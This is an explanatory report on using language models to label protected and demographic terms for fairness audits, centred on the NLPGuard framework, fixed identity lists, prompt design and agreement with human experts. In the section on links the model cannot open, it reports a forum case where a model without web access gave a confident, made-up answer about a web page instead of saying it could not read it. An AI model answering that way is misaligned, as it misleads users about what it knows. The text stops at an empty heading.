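# Using language models to label protected and demographic terms: reliability, errors and human checks

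## What is a protected term, and why does fairness work need one labelled?

A protected term is a word or phrase that refers to a protected attribute or to a group of people who share one. Common examples are "Muslim", "deaf" and "gay". A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or religion, that a law or policy forbids as a basis for unfair treatment. Researchers who check whether software treats groups of people fairly often need to know which words in a text are protected terms. For years they used fixed word lists or paid people to decide. Since about 2023, some have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

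The need comes up, for example, with toxicity classifiers, which estimate how likely a comment is to be rude or abusive. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave one such classifier three harmless sentences, and it scored all of them above 0.5, the usual cut-off for toxicity. The sentence "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged." scored 0.88, a sentence in favour of a bill on homosexual marriage scored 0.62, and a cheerful remark that a city has many black people scored 0.53. They then calculated how much each word raised or lowered the score, and "gay", "homosexual" and "black" stood out.

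That calculation yields only words and numbers. It does not separate "gay", which names a sexual orientation, from a swear word that also raises the score. Someone has to label which words refer to groups before anyone can say that the classifier relies on them.

### The attribute, the group and the word

Race is an attribute, and Black is one of its values, or groups. The word "black" refers to that group in some sentences and to the colour of a desk in others. Angelina Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, calls the attribute an "axis" and the value a "group". Writers on fairness do not always distinguish attributes, groups and words. Greco and colleagues call the words "protected attributes", so when they report that a classifier relies on 93 protected attributes, they mean 93 words.

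The looseness does little harm when the data are in a table. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes an IBM software toolkit of the same name. The user names the column that holds the protected attribute, then the value that counts as privileged because that group has historically had an advantage. Text has no such column. Many words can refer to one group, one word can have several senses, and a sentence can make clear which group it means without using any of the group's usual names. Labelling protected terms in text is roughly equivalent to naming the column, but it takes far more judgement.

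Even for tables, the user chooses which attributes to treat as protected. Bellamy and colleagues write that protected attributes "are not universal, but are application specific".

### Protected, sensitive and demographic

People use "demographic", "protected" and "sensitive" almost interchangeably. Angelina Wang thinks this is harmless when a method is meant to work for any group, but a mistake when law or privacy is involved. "Demographic" is the broadest term. It covers any characteristic of a population, and marketers stretch it to include hobbies, interests and number of children. "Protected" comes from anti-discrimination law, and what it covers depends on the country and the context, since housing and hiring can fall under different rules. "Sensitive" usually describes data that people have reason to keep private. Genetic information is both sensitive and protected, but it is not a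 demographic characteristic.

Legal lists differ because the laws have different purposes. The UK's Equality Act 2010, which aims to prevent unfair treatment, names nine characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which controls the handling of personal data, sets aside special categories that include racial origin, religion, political opinions, genetic and biometric data, and trade union membership. Age and sex are only on the British list, and trade union membership is only on the European one.

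The lists differ more in other countries. Angelina Wang notes that Indian law protects against caste discrimination but has no specific safeguards for age, that South Africa protects people by HIV status, and that New Zealand forbids discrimination on political opinion. In the United States, the main law on age discrimination at work covers only people aged 40 and over, but a law on federally funded programmes covers other ages too. So whether a word like "youngster" matters to an American auditor could depend on which system they are auditing.

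Companies write their own lists. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM use 97 keywords in ten classes. Race and nationality are separate classes, and the team says the list has nothing for age, marital status or political belief. Meta has published a longer list of demographic terms, drawn from words that groups use for themselves as well as common dictionary terms.

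Whether a word is protected therefore depends on which list is used. "Elderly" is protected under the Equality Act, but it falls outside the GDPR's special categories and fits none of IBM's classes. "Trade unionist" falls within the GDPR's special categories but is not protected under the Equality Act.

The purpose of the labelling also has to be specified, because it affects which words should count. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech classifiers, deliberately left slurs out of its list of group words. A racial slur plainly refers to race, but it is also fair evidence that a comment is toxic, so a classifier should be able to rely on it. Someone counting how often a body of text refers to Black people might well want the same slur included. Similarly, the pronoun "she" reveals sex, which matters a great deal in a program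 that sorts job applicants but hardly at all in one that sorts recipes.

### What people do with the labels

In an audit, a researcher extracts the words that weigh most in a classifier's predictions and counts how many are protected terms. Greco and colleagues did this for classifiers that guess a person's occupation from an online biography. Of the 400 words that counted most towards "nurse", 11 related to gender, including "she" and "her", compared with 2 for "attorney".

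Wang and colleagues audit single predictions instead of whole classifiers. They take a comment that mentions one group, replace the group words with those for another group, and run the classifier again. They measure unfairness for that comment as the gap between the original probability and the average over the swapped versions. A fair classifier's output should hardly change when only the group does. They find that the better of the methods that score each word's contribution can pick out unfair predictions without any swapping. These methods are unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers, where measuring unfairness on a sample of comments works better and usually takes less computation.

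Developers also use the labels to change training data. They can delete protected terms, delete every sentence that contains one, or add copies of each sentence with the group swapped. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on comments about race with such copies added, the average unfairness of single predictions fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But it also widened the gap between black and white groups in the share of toxic comments missed, from about 10 points to about 18. Developers can instead leave the data unchanged and add a penalty during training whenever the classifier relies on a listed word. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that this usually improved fairness on several measures with little loss of accuracy. All of these methods require someone to identify the group words first.

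Researchers also measure how large bodies of text describe different groups. Udagawa and colleagues searched a sample of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train many language models, for their 97 keywords. They sorted the sentences by whether they portrayed the group positively, neutrally or negatively. More than 20% of the sentences about white people were negative, a much higher share than for the other racial groups. Words such as "supremacist" and "racists" were prominent in those negative sentences. Labelling errors directly distort results like these, because the totals include every "Asian cuisine" wrongly counted as a mention of Asian people and every "blind date" wrongly counted as a mention of disability.

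### Fairness through unawareness

Deleting protected terms is based on "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a decision procedure is fair so long as it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. The usual cautionary example is Amazon's experimental recruitment tool, which learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women". For text, Greco and colleagues restate the principle as a rule that a classifier should not use words associated with protected characteristics unless the task requires them.

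The idea is attractive because it is simple to state and check. It also fits American law, which can forbid the alternative of giving the procedure group membership so that it can correct for it. Angelina Wang explains that a US government body that wants to use racial categories, even to undo past discrimination, must meet the strictest standard of judicial review. Deleting protected terms need not reduce accuracy, either. When Greco and colleagues deleted them from the training data of their toxicity classifier, the number of protected terms among its 400 most influential words fell from 93 to 40, and its accuracy on toxic comments rose slightly.

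The main weakness of removing protected terms is that other words can stand in for them. Statisticians routinely estimate Americans' race from surname and address, and a text classifier can do something similar with a proxy term, a word such as "headscarf" that names no group but lets a reader infer one. A classifier could therefore still treat groups differently even with every protected term on the list removed.

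When protected terms are deleted from training data, a retrained classifier can start relying on other protected terms. Greco and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative posts about the 2019 Indian election, and 16 of its 200 most influential negative words were protected terms. After they deleted those words from the negative training examples and retrained, the top 200 again included 16 protected terms, only 2 of them from the original set. Deleting whole sentences instead left 8. This was one dataset, and the deletions worked much better on toxicity, but the result is a good reason to repeat the audit after retraining, which requires labels for words that nobody looked at the first time.

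### Fixed lists of identity terms

Until recently, the labels mostly came from manually compiled lists. The best-known list comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Their toxicity classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. They traced the fault to its training data, about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. To look for other words with the same problem, they wrote down 51 common identity terms.

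The list showed where the training data needed more harmless examples, which the team took from Wikipedia articles. The team also put the listed identity terms into friendly and hateful template sentences to make a test set of 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences more often for one term than for the rest, the difference must come from the term, because the sentences are otherwise the same. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) used this test to show that a later version of Google's Perspective classifier had less bias around words like "gay", though some remained.

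Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019) used the list as one of their starting points in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (they count 50 terms). Greco and colleagues drew on both papers for the 51-term dictionary they compared with newer methods. Researchers still use lists. The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues takes its group words from papers of 2017 and 2024 and covers black and white, female and male, and Christian, Muslim and Jewish. A list is a defensible choice for a controlled experiment, since swapping one group for another requires knowing exactly which words to exchange. Wang and colleagues also report that their findings hold with other sets of words.

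Lists do badly at finding protected terms in unfamiliar text. When Greco and colleagues ran the 51-term dictionary over the 400 most influential words of their toxicity classifier, it marked 9 as protected. Two human experts, working separately and using the Equality Act as their guide, marked 72 and 66. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Dixon and colleagues wrote the dictionary to probe a classifier with common terms and called the work a first step. But people do use such lists to detect protected terms, and this one missed most of those the experts marked.

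One problem is that lists of identity terms can be incomplete. The classifier in *SS-BERT* (2021) relied on a list that lacked "irish", "asian", "chinese" and "liberal", and it misclassified some comments containing those words. The list matched between 4% and 21% of comments, depending on the dataset, but this is weaker evidence of poor coverage than the missing words, since many comments mention no group at all.

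An incomplete list can also leave a classifier worse off than no list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested an existing method that reduces the weight of listed identity terms in a classifier of misogynist posts. One measure was how well the classifier tells hateful from harmless sentences that contain the same identity term, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. It scored 71 without any correction, 78 with the full list, and 69 with some of the terms missing. With the incomplete list, two related measures stayed about level with the uncorrected classifier, but accuracy on hateful content in ordinary posts fell badly. The paper's wider point is that developers who use a list must choose in advance which groups it covers, so a list of words for women does nothing about bias involving religion.

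Greco and colleagues argue that lists also go out of date as slang changes, but they don't measure how quickly this happens. And because a list matches words without their context, "black" gets the same label in "a black desk" and "a black colleague".

Some researchers have tried to do without lists. Badjatiya and colleagues feed a classifier one word at a time and flag any word that it scores as hateful on its own. In their illustration, "Muslims" gets a probability of 0.81, but the method can also flag words that have nothing to do with any group. In their data, the classifier had also learned to treat "dirty", "gotta" and the name "Kat" as signs of hate. Attanasio and colleagues train the classifier to spread its attention over the whole sentence, which makes it depend less on any single word. On the misogyny test, this did slightly better than the full list. Neither method identifies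 what a word refers to, so a developer who has to show that a hiring tool ignores religion still needs someone to sort the words by meaning.

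## How is a language model set up to label protected terms?

A researcher who wants a language model to label protected terms has to give it an input, a set of categories and a format for the answer. A clear published example is NLPGuard, the framework Greco and colleagues used for their audits. NLPGuard has three components. The explainer ranks the words that most influence a classifier. The identifier, the only component that uses the language model, labels the protected terms among those words. The moderator changes the training data so that a retrained classifier relies less on those terms.

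### Choosing the words to label

In their main test, Greco and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on 153,164 Wikipedia comments, and it flagged 36,148 as toxic. They scored the words in the flagged comments with Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blank input, moves the numbers that represent each word in small steps towards their real values, and measures at each step how sensitive the classifier's output is to each word. A word's score is the sum of those sensitivities, weighted by how far its numbers moved, so a high score means the word pushed the output strongly towards "toxic".

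A word's score varies from comment to comment, so the explainer averages its scores across all its occurrences. This lets a rare word rank as high as a common one, which helps with finding unusual terms, but the ranking no longer shows how many comments a word affects. The team kept the top 400 words, about a tenth of the total. Deleting lower-ranked words from the test comments reduced the classifier's accuracy less.

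The choice of explanation method affects which words get labelled. The team also tried SHAP, which estimates a word's influence by changing parts of the text and rerunning the classifier. Only 307 words appeared in both methods' top 400, so SHAP would have changed almost a quarter of the candidates. The team chose Integrated Gradients because deleting its highest-ranked words reduced the classifier's accuracy more, which suggests it was better at finding the most influential words, and because it took about 0.2 seconds per text, compared with 30 for SHAP. Since the team ranked words by how strongly they push the classifier towards "toxic", a protected term that makes the classifier treat comments as harmless would probably never reach the labelling stage.

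### The three prompts

The identifier sends the 400 words to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model. The first prompt contains definitions of the nine characteristics in the UK's Equality Act. The definition of sex is just "A man or a woman", while the entry for pregnancy and maternity is much longer and mentions breastfeeding and the 26 weeks after a birth. Race covers colour, nationality, citizenship and ethnic or national origins, so "Mexican" and "black" belong in the same category. Religion includes having no religion, so "atheist" belongs there. The definitions describe people whom the law protects, and the model has to infer which words refer to them.

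The second prompt lists nine links to guidance from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, one for each category.

The third prompt contains the question, and the program sends it again for each word. The model must reply with one category, a reliability score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. If no category fits, it must answer "None", again with a score and an explanation. The answer has to be a single line with exactly two vertical bars, because a program splits it at the bars. The prompt includes the warning "otherwise, I cannot process your response". According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page, the model does not support structured outputs, a feature that forces answers into a fixed format. The team therefore had to ask for the format in words.

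For "homosexual", GPT-3.5-Turbo returned the category sexual orientation, a score of 100 and an explanation that the word indicates attraction to people of the same sex. For "headscarf", it returned religion and belief, a score of 90 and an explanation that headscarves are "commonly associated with religious beliefs, particularly in Islam". NLPGuard counts a word as protected if the model gives it any of the nine categories, so it counts both words equally.

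Greco and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, to 0.3. A low value makes sense here because labels should be consistent. They also tried values up to 0.7 and saw no major differences. Papers often leave out small settings like this.

The moderator then edits the training data. It can delete the labelled words or the sentences that contain them. It can also replace each word with one of its five nearest neighbours (the words with the most similar numerical representations), add a new copy of the sentence for each neighbour, or replace the word with a more general one, such as "animal" for "dog". Replacement is risky because words similar to a protected term are often protected terms themselves, and the team suggests this is one reason why deletion worked better.

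### Time and cost

Labelling is quick. In a run on the "nurse" classifier, the identifier took 534 seconds to label 400 words, about 1.3 seconds each. That was about a quarter of the 35 minutes NLPGuard took to produce the new training data. Retraining the classifier took another 90 minutes.

Labelling words with a model is also cheap. If every request carries all three prompts, it uses roughly 1,000 tokens, the word fragments by which OpenAI charges. At OpenAI's listed price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, labelling 400 words would cost about 25 cents. Across all their experiments, Greco and colleagues labelled 15,000 words, 540 of them as protected, which would cost less than $10 on the same assumptions. They have published the resulting dictionary. By comparison, their paid human labellers gave about five answers per word, and 246 people passed the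 quality checks.

Anyone repeating the work now has to use a different model. NLPGuard's *Identifier API Documentation* gives GPT-3.5-Turbo as the default, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as its shutdown date. Switching is fairly easy because the code also has a version for Llama models, which accepts a custom prompt. However, the published agreement with human experts applies only to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

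### Links that the model cannot open

The second prompt probably did very little. NLPGuard sends requests to the model through OpenAI's API, and its documentation describes a call that takes a word, a temperature and a model name. According to OpenAI's guide to web search, developers have to switch on web access as a tool, and only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can open a page. GPT-3.5-Turbo is not a reasoning model.

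The API's lack of web access was easy to miss because the ChatGPT website could search the web. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can Prompt to API ask ChatGPT to Access Internet and obtain information?*, a user asked about the contents of a web page through the API. The model returned a confident wrong answer instead of an error message. Another user explained that a model without web access may produce whatever answer is likely.

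GPT-3.5-Turbo received nine web addresses but not the guidance they link to. Most of the addresses include the category name, as in "age-discrimination", but the one for pregnancy and maternity ends in "node/5916", which does not identify the category. The model may have seen some of the guidance in its training data, which run to September 2021, but including a link does not guarantee that.

The simple fix is to paste the relevant guidance into the prompt. For research, this is better than web search because the pasted text stays the same when the website changes. A developer with a newer model could turn on web search instead, but OpenAI notes that the model can still answer without searching. The developer would then have to check the list of actions in the response to see whether the model opened the page.

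### One word, no sentence

NLPGuard gives the model each word without the sentences it came from, so "black" gets one label for the whole dataset, as it would in a fixed list. If that label is "race", the moderator also deletes the word from sentences about furniture. Greco and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

There are decent reasons to label each word on its own rather than in context. The explainer produces one score per word, so one label per word matches its output. Other people can reuse the labels as a dictionary. Labelling words in context would take thousands of judgements instead of 400, which is expensive with human labellers. It would also mean sending people's sentences to an outside company, and single words reveal much less.

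In a small test, the team repeated the labelling with up to ten example sentences for each word, and 75% of the labels overlapped with those for the word alone. Some contradicted each other, especially where the sentences were long. The team doesn't report which set was closer to human judgement, so the test shows that context changes many labels but not that it improves them. Udagawa and colleagues label each keyword within its sentence, which is the more common solution for words with several meanings.

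Labelling single words is also limited, even with context, because many group names are phrases, such as "hard of hearing" or "people of colour". The explainer splits these into single words before passing them to the model, and neither "hard" nor "hearing" means much alone.

### One category per word

The third prompt includes the instruction "You must assign one category", but some words fit two. "Latina" refers to sex and ethnicity, "lesbian" to sex and sexual orientation, "grandmother" to sex and age, and "wife" to sex and marriage. The model has to drop one attribute each time, and the prompt doesn't specify which.

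Labelling "Latina" as race rather than gender doesn't affect NLPGuard's headline counts, which only record whether a word is protected. It matters when the categories are used separately. In one experiment, Greco and colleagues deleted only gender-related words from the biographies used to train occupation classifiers. If the model had labelled "Latina" as race, the word would have stayed in the training data and could still have revealed that the person was a woman. Counts of protected terms by category would be wrong for the same reason, especially for groups defined by more than one attribute.

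The human labellers also had to choose one category, but about five people labelled each word, and NLPGuard adds up their votes across all nine categories. If two people chose race, one chose sex and two chose "None of the above", the word would count as protected by three votes to two. The votes would also show how the labellers were split, which a single answer from a model cannot do.

A researcher can avoid the problem by asking about each category separately. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) does this with public comments that may mention Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism. It uses one prompt for each religion because a comment can mention several or none. The study labels whole comments rather than single words, but the same method can be used for words. It requires more requests, though. Nine questions for each of 400 words would take about 80 minutes at NLPGuard's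 speed if the program sent them one at a time. Letting the model list every category that applies would be quicker.

### "None" but no "unsure"

NLPGuard lets the model label a word "None" if it fits none of the nine categories, but has no "unsure" option. Whether "black" refers to race depends on the sentence, yet the model must label the word as race or "None" without seeing one. A person reading the results cannot tell this forced label from an easy one, such as the label for "homosexual". The human labellers had no "unsure" option either, so comparing their labels with the model's does not show how often either would have used it.

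A low reliability score could mean "unsure", but the rule for counting protected terms uses only the category, so a word with a score of 20 would count as much as one with a score of 100. A prompt can offer an "unsure" option without settling whether the scores are informative enough to use as a cut-off.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) has a more useful set of answers. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads posts from a Reddit forum and estimates whether a reader could infer the author's demographic group. It chooses one of five levels: "stated", "clear", "probable", "weak" or "none". It also returns the most likely group and a short quotation from the post that reveals it. The task differs from labelling protected terms, because the group is the author's and the model is explicitly prompted to infer it. But the levels would transfer well. A researcher could accept "stated", send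 "probable" to a human and discard "weak". The quotation also helps, because a program can check that it appears in the post and a person can judge it in a few seconds.

The program also needs to record answers in the wrong format separately, because treating them as "None" would undercount protected terms. NLPGuard's code returns a log of exceptions alongside the labels. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a study of the fictional characters that language models create, is stricter. It records any answer that fails its format check as a failure and never converts it into a label.

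### Named or only hinted at

"Headscarf" is on NLPGuard's list because of how Greco and colleagues worded the question. They asked the model how it would classify each word, but asked human labellers the narrower question of whether the word was "referring to" one of the categories. A proxy term like "headscarf" fits the first question better than the second. The team considers the model's ability to find such words an advantage.

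The looser wording may partly explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled more words as protected than either expert did. It can't fully explain such differences, though, because the paid labellers had the narrower question and still labelled 108 words as protected, compared with the model's 93.

As with slurs and pronouns, whether proxy terms belong on the list depends on its purpose. Including "headscarf" helps keep religion out of a hiring tool, but it would add fashion articles to a count of how often a newspaper mentions Muslims. The prompt should therefore specify whether to include proxy terms, and NLPGuard's does not.

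Two pipelines from 2026 tell the model not to infer protected details. One of them, *PAINT* (2026), uses a language model to extract patients' details from medical texts. Its prompt limits race and ethnicity to explicit mentions and adds: "Do NOT infer from names, locations, or other indirect signals." The model copies sex and occupation as written, and gives age as an exact number with its unit, such as "45 years". The team still asks clinicians to check the results.

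*Who Should Be Generated?* applies a similar rule to its fictional characters. The model may label a character's race, religion, sexual orientation or gender only from explicit evidence in the text, not from names, occupations or cultural cues. Compared with human labels, its precision was 0.905 and its recall 0.945, averaged across categories, so about one in ten of the model's labels was wrong and it missed about one in twenty of the human labels. These are good results for identifying a character's attributes, which is easier in some ways than deciding whether an isolated word is a protected term, because the model has a whole passage to read and the texts were written by other language models rather than by hostile people online.

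### Marking every group in a passage

NLPGuard starts with a list of words and sorts them. The alternative, open extraction, gives the model a passage and has it write down every group the passage mentions. Because the model isn't limited to a list of candidates, it can return phrases and names that nobody thought to look for.

In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, Magu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used this method on 190,599 texts that another model, Mistral 7B, produced when researchers repeatedly told it to make a statement about some group more toxic. The team wanted to know which groups the abuse spread to, and especially whether it reached people with mental illnesses. They prompted Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to extract "communities of shared identity" from the texts.

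The prompt lists 15 kinds of community, with examples. Part of the list reads "migration status (e.g., "immigrants", "refugees"), regional groups (e.g., "Middle-Eastern", "South Asian")". Others include professions, political affiliation, "rich" and "poor", and environmentalists. The list is much wider than the Equality Act's, and the prompt describes it as incomplete. In this report's terms, the prompt covers demographic terms and some others, so a researcher who needs only protected terms would have to filter the results. The prompt excludes places, events, named individuals and words as general as "people" or "society".

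Open extraction handles "Latina" better because its prompt allows a group to have several categories. The prompt also accepts combined groups such as "white people with disabilities". Unlike NLPGuard, it accepts phrases of any length.

Letting the model name groups in its own words creates more work afterwards. The model returned 24,699 distinct names, including "Muslims", "Moslems" and "followers of Islam" for the same people. One researcher went through the 2,500 most common names by hand and merged the duplicates. Two other people checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with almost all of them, but they checked only the merging, not whether Llama had found the right groups. To pick out the mental health groups, the team then searched the names for 390 terms from a fixed list of disorders and removed false matches such as "mental health professionals".

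Missed groups are also harder to notice with open extraction. They don't appear in the output, so someone has to read the original passages to find them. NLPGuard labels every word, so a person can check the words marked "None" for mistakes.

The prompt has mistakes that could cause omissions. Its list of categories leaves out gender, although the worked examples use it. The passage in the first example mentions women and LGBTQ people among other groups, but the sample answer includes neither. Models tend to copy the pattern of their examples, so this example may have led Llama to skip groups. Another line gives the categories of "Black Americans" as "Black" and "American", which are groups, not categories. Nobody has measured how these mistakes affected the results, but they are easy to find by checking the prompt against its own rules.

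A narrower prompt avoids some of this but leaves more to the model. In *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), a study of automatic summaries of medical research, GPT-4.1-nano receives an abstract and an instruction to extract all age-related terms without adding to the text. The prompt doesn't define "age-related" or give examples. "Aged 40 to 65" obviously qualifies, but the model also has to classify borderline words like "retired" or "menopausal", and may do so inconsistently across abstracts.

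The biggest obstacle to reusing the prompt from Magu and colleagues in a fairness audit is that it extracts groups only from toxic text. One of its examples praises women for their kindness and strength, and the correct output is an empty list. This suits a study of abuse, but an auditor looking for harmless comments that a classifier wrongly flags needs the mentions this prompt leaves out. The auditor would have to identify groups separately from judging toxicity.

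## How closely do the labels agree with human ones?

The most direct evidence comes from Greco and colleagues, who tested NLPGuard's labels on 400 words. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed fairly well with two human experts, though less well than the experts agreed with each other. It did better than crowdworkers, who are people recruited online and paid for small tasks. When it disagreed with the experts, it had usually labelled a word as protected that they had not.

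### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of words that two labellers label the same way. It is misleading when most words are not protected. One expert marked 72 of the 400 words as protected, so a program that labelled every word "not protected" would agree with that expert on the other 328, or 82%, without finding any protected terms.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

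kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would match if each kept their own number of "protected" labels but assigned them at random. The expert marked 18% of the words, and GPT-3.5-Turbo marked 93 words, or 23.25%. At random, they would both mark a word 4.2% of the time (0.18 × 0.2325) and both leave it unmarked 62.9% of the time (0.82 × 0.7675), so chance agreement is about 67%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 33 percentage points that their actual agreement covers. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the program that always answers "not protected" scores 0.

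### The test on 400 words

The table compares the two experts with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowdworkers and the 51-term dictionary on the toxicity classifier's 400 most influential words.

| Labeller | Words marked as protected | Kappa with Expert 1 | Kappa with Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 72 | – | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 66 | 0.81 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Crowdworkers | 108 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
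| Fixed dictionary | 9 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Following a widely used scale from 1977, Greco and colleagues call agreement of 0.81 "almost perfect", 0.67 "substantial" and 0.56 "moderate". These names are only conventions, and the same set of model labels falls into two different classes here depending on which expert is the reference.

The test is also fairly small, at 400 words. By the usual formula for sampling error, a kappa of 0.67 on a test that size has a margin of about 0.09 either way. Sampling error could therefore explain the difference between the model's two scores, but not the difference between 0.67 and the dictionary's 0.19.

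### What a kappa of 0.67 means

A kappa of 0.67 is hard to picture. The published results don't include the number of words each pair of labellers had in common, but anyone can calculate it from the totals and the kappas. Rearranging the formula gives the observed agreement between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Expert 1:

observed agreement = 0.671 + 0.67 × (1 − 0.671) ≈ 0.89

The expert and the model gave the same label to about 89% of the words and disagreed on about 43. The expert marked 72 words and the model marked 93. If they both marked n words, then (72 − n) + (93 − n) ≈ 43, so n is about 61.

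The model found 61 of the 72 words that Expert 1 marked as protected, a recall of 85%. It labelled 93 words as protected, and Expert 1 also marked 61 of these, a precision of 66%.

The calculation assumes that the kappas compare yes/no labels and ignore which of the nine categories a labeller chose. The dictionary's results support this. If all nine of its words were also on both experts' lists, the formula gives kappas of 0.19 and 0.21, exactly the published figures. The same method works for the other labellers:

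| Labeller | Words shared with Expert 1 | Missed | Extra | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 58 | 14 | 8 | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61 | 11 | 32 | 85% | 66% |
| Crowdworkers | 53 | 19 | 55 | 74% | 49% |
| Fixed dictionary | 9 | 63 | 0 | 13% | 100% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo found slightly more of Expert 1's words than Expert 2 did. Its lower kappa comes entirely from the 32 extra words it marked. Everything the dictionary marked was right, but it missed seven in eight of Expert 1's words. It still agreed with Expert 1 on 84% of all the words, so raw agreement is a poor measure here.

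The model did worse against Expert 2. It found 51 of that expert's 66 words (77% recall), and its precision was only 55%.

At least 28 of the model's 93 words were on neither expert's list, so one expert's strictness can't explain all the extra words. Expert 1 marked 61 of the model's words. Only 14 of Expert 1's words were missing from Expert 2's list, so at least 47 of those 61 were on both lists. Expert 2 marked 51 of the model's words, so at most 4 of them were missing from Expert 1's list. Together, the experts therefore marked at most 65 of the model's 93 words.

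Some of these words may be proxy terms like "headscarf", which the model's prompt allowed. Others may be words that many people would count. The model and the crowdworkers both marked 66 words, but the crowdworkers shared only 53 with Expert 1, so the model and the crowdworkers agreed on at least 13 words that Expert 1 rejected. The words came from toxic comments, so these 13 or more are likely to include insults. Labellers could reasonably disagree about whether an insult used mainly against women refers to women as a group, even though it is clearly connected with sex.

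Deleting 32 more terms does little harm when the goal is to remove protected terms from training data. But a count of the protected terms a classifier relies on would be 93, instead of the 72 Expert 1 would have counted.

A word that the model labelled as race and an expert labelled as religion also counts as agreement, so these figures don't show how often the model's categories are right.

### Does the model beat crowdworkers?

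Greco and colleagues conclude that the model outperforms crowdworkers at this task, and on their test it clearly did. By the same calculation, the model and the crowdworkers labeled 69 words differently. Expert 1 agreed with the model on 50 of these and with the crowdworkers on 19. For Expert 2, the split was 45 to 24. Splits this uneven would rarely occur by chance.

The model and the crowdworkers got different instructions. The model received the Equality Act definitions, while the published question for crowdworkers lists only the category names. Most of the crowdworkers were in the United States, and the question doesn't state that British law counts nationality as part of race. Someone who didn't know this could sensibly answer "None of the above" for "Mexican".

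The paper describes giving crowdworkers only one definition, that of toxic language. This was for a quality check in which they also rated how toxic each word was. The team mixed in 15 easy words, such as "friendly", and discarded the answers of anyone who rated them wrongly. This check removes people who click at random, but not people who misunderstand the protected categories. Asking about toxicity next to every word could have encouraged some people to treat insults as protected terms, though nobody has tested this.

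Instructions affect the quality of labels, at least for models. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark errors in automatically written texts such as weather forecasts. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Removing the detailed guidelines cut Llama 3.3's score from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. Finding errors in a forecast is a different task from labelling protected terms, but definitions probably help people as well as models.

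The choice of experts may also have favoured the model. Both were members of the research team, with backgrounds in human-computer interaction and responsible AI. They read the Equality Act and agreed on how to label the words before working separately. The definitions given to the model describe the same law, so the model and the experts had much the same material, which the crowdworkers lacked. This probably explains part of the model's advantage.

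That advantage is fair if the aim is to apply the Equality Act. It matters more if the aim is to find words that ordinary readers connect with a group, because then there is no good reason to prefer two specialists to 246 crowdworkers. Two people are also too few to give very reliable reference labels, even though these two differed in age and ethnicity. Labellers who belong to the group a slur targets often disagree about it, so a different pair could have produced a different list.

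In the published test, the model's labels agreed more closely with those of two prepared experts than the crowdworkers' labels did. But the model had legal definitions, while the crowdworkers had only category names. A fairer test would give both the same definitions and use experts from outside the team, though the model might still do better.

### Only one set of words

Greco and colleagues report expert labels for the toxicity classifier's words, but not for the words from company reviews, election posts and biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled later. The published agreement between expert and model labels covers 400 of the roughly 15,000 words the model labelled.

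The other words must have been quite different from these 400. Expert 1 left 328 of the 400 unmarked, and the model labelled 32 of those as protected, a false positive rate of about 10%. At that rate, the model would produce well over 1,000 false positives on the full set of 15,000 words. But it labelled only 540 of them as protected, so its false positive rate on the full set cannot have been much above 4%, even if every one of those labels was wrong.

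The likely reason is that words from toxic comments include many borderline cases, while most words in biographies and reviews have nothing to do with any group. This suggests a favorable false positive rate, but it doesn't show how many of the 540 labels are correct. Protected terms are also much rarer in the larger set, so even a few false positives can make up a large share of the words the model marks. The precision of the published dictionary is therefore unknown.

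Agreement also changes when labellers see a word in a sentence. Udagawa and colleagues tested whether people and models could decide if a keyword refers to a group in its context, and report kappas of 0.56 to 0.70 both among people and between people and models. The models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though these people agreed less than NLPGuard's experts did.

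### Where the wider claim comes from

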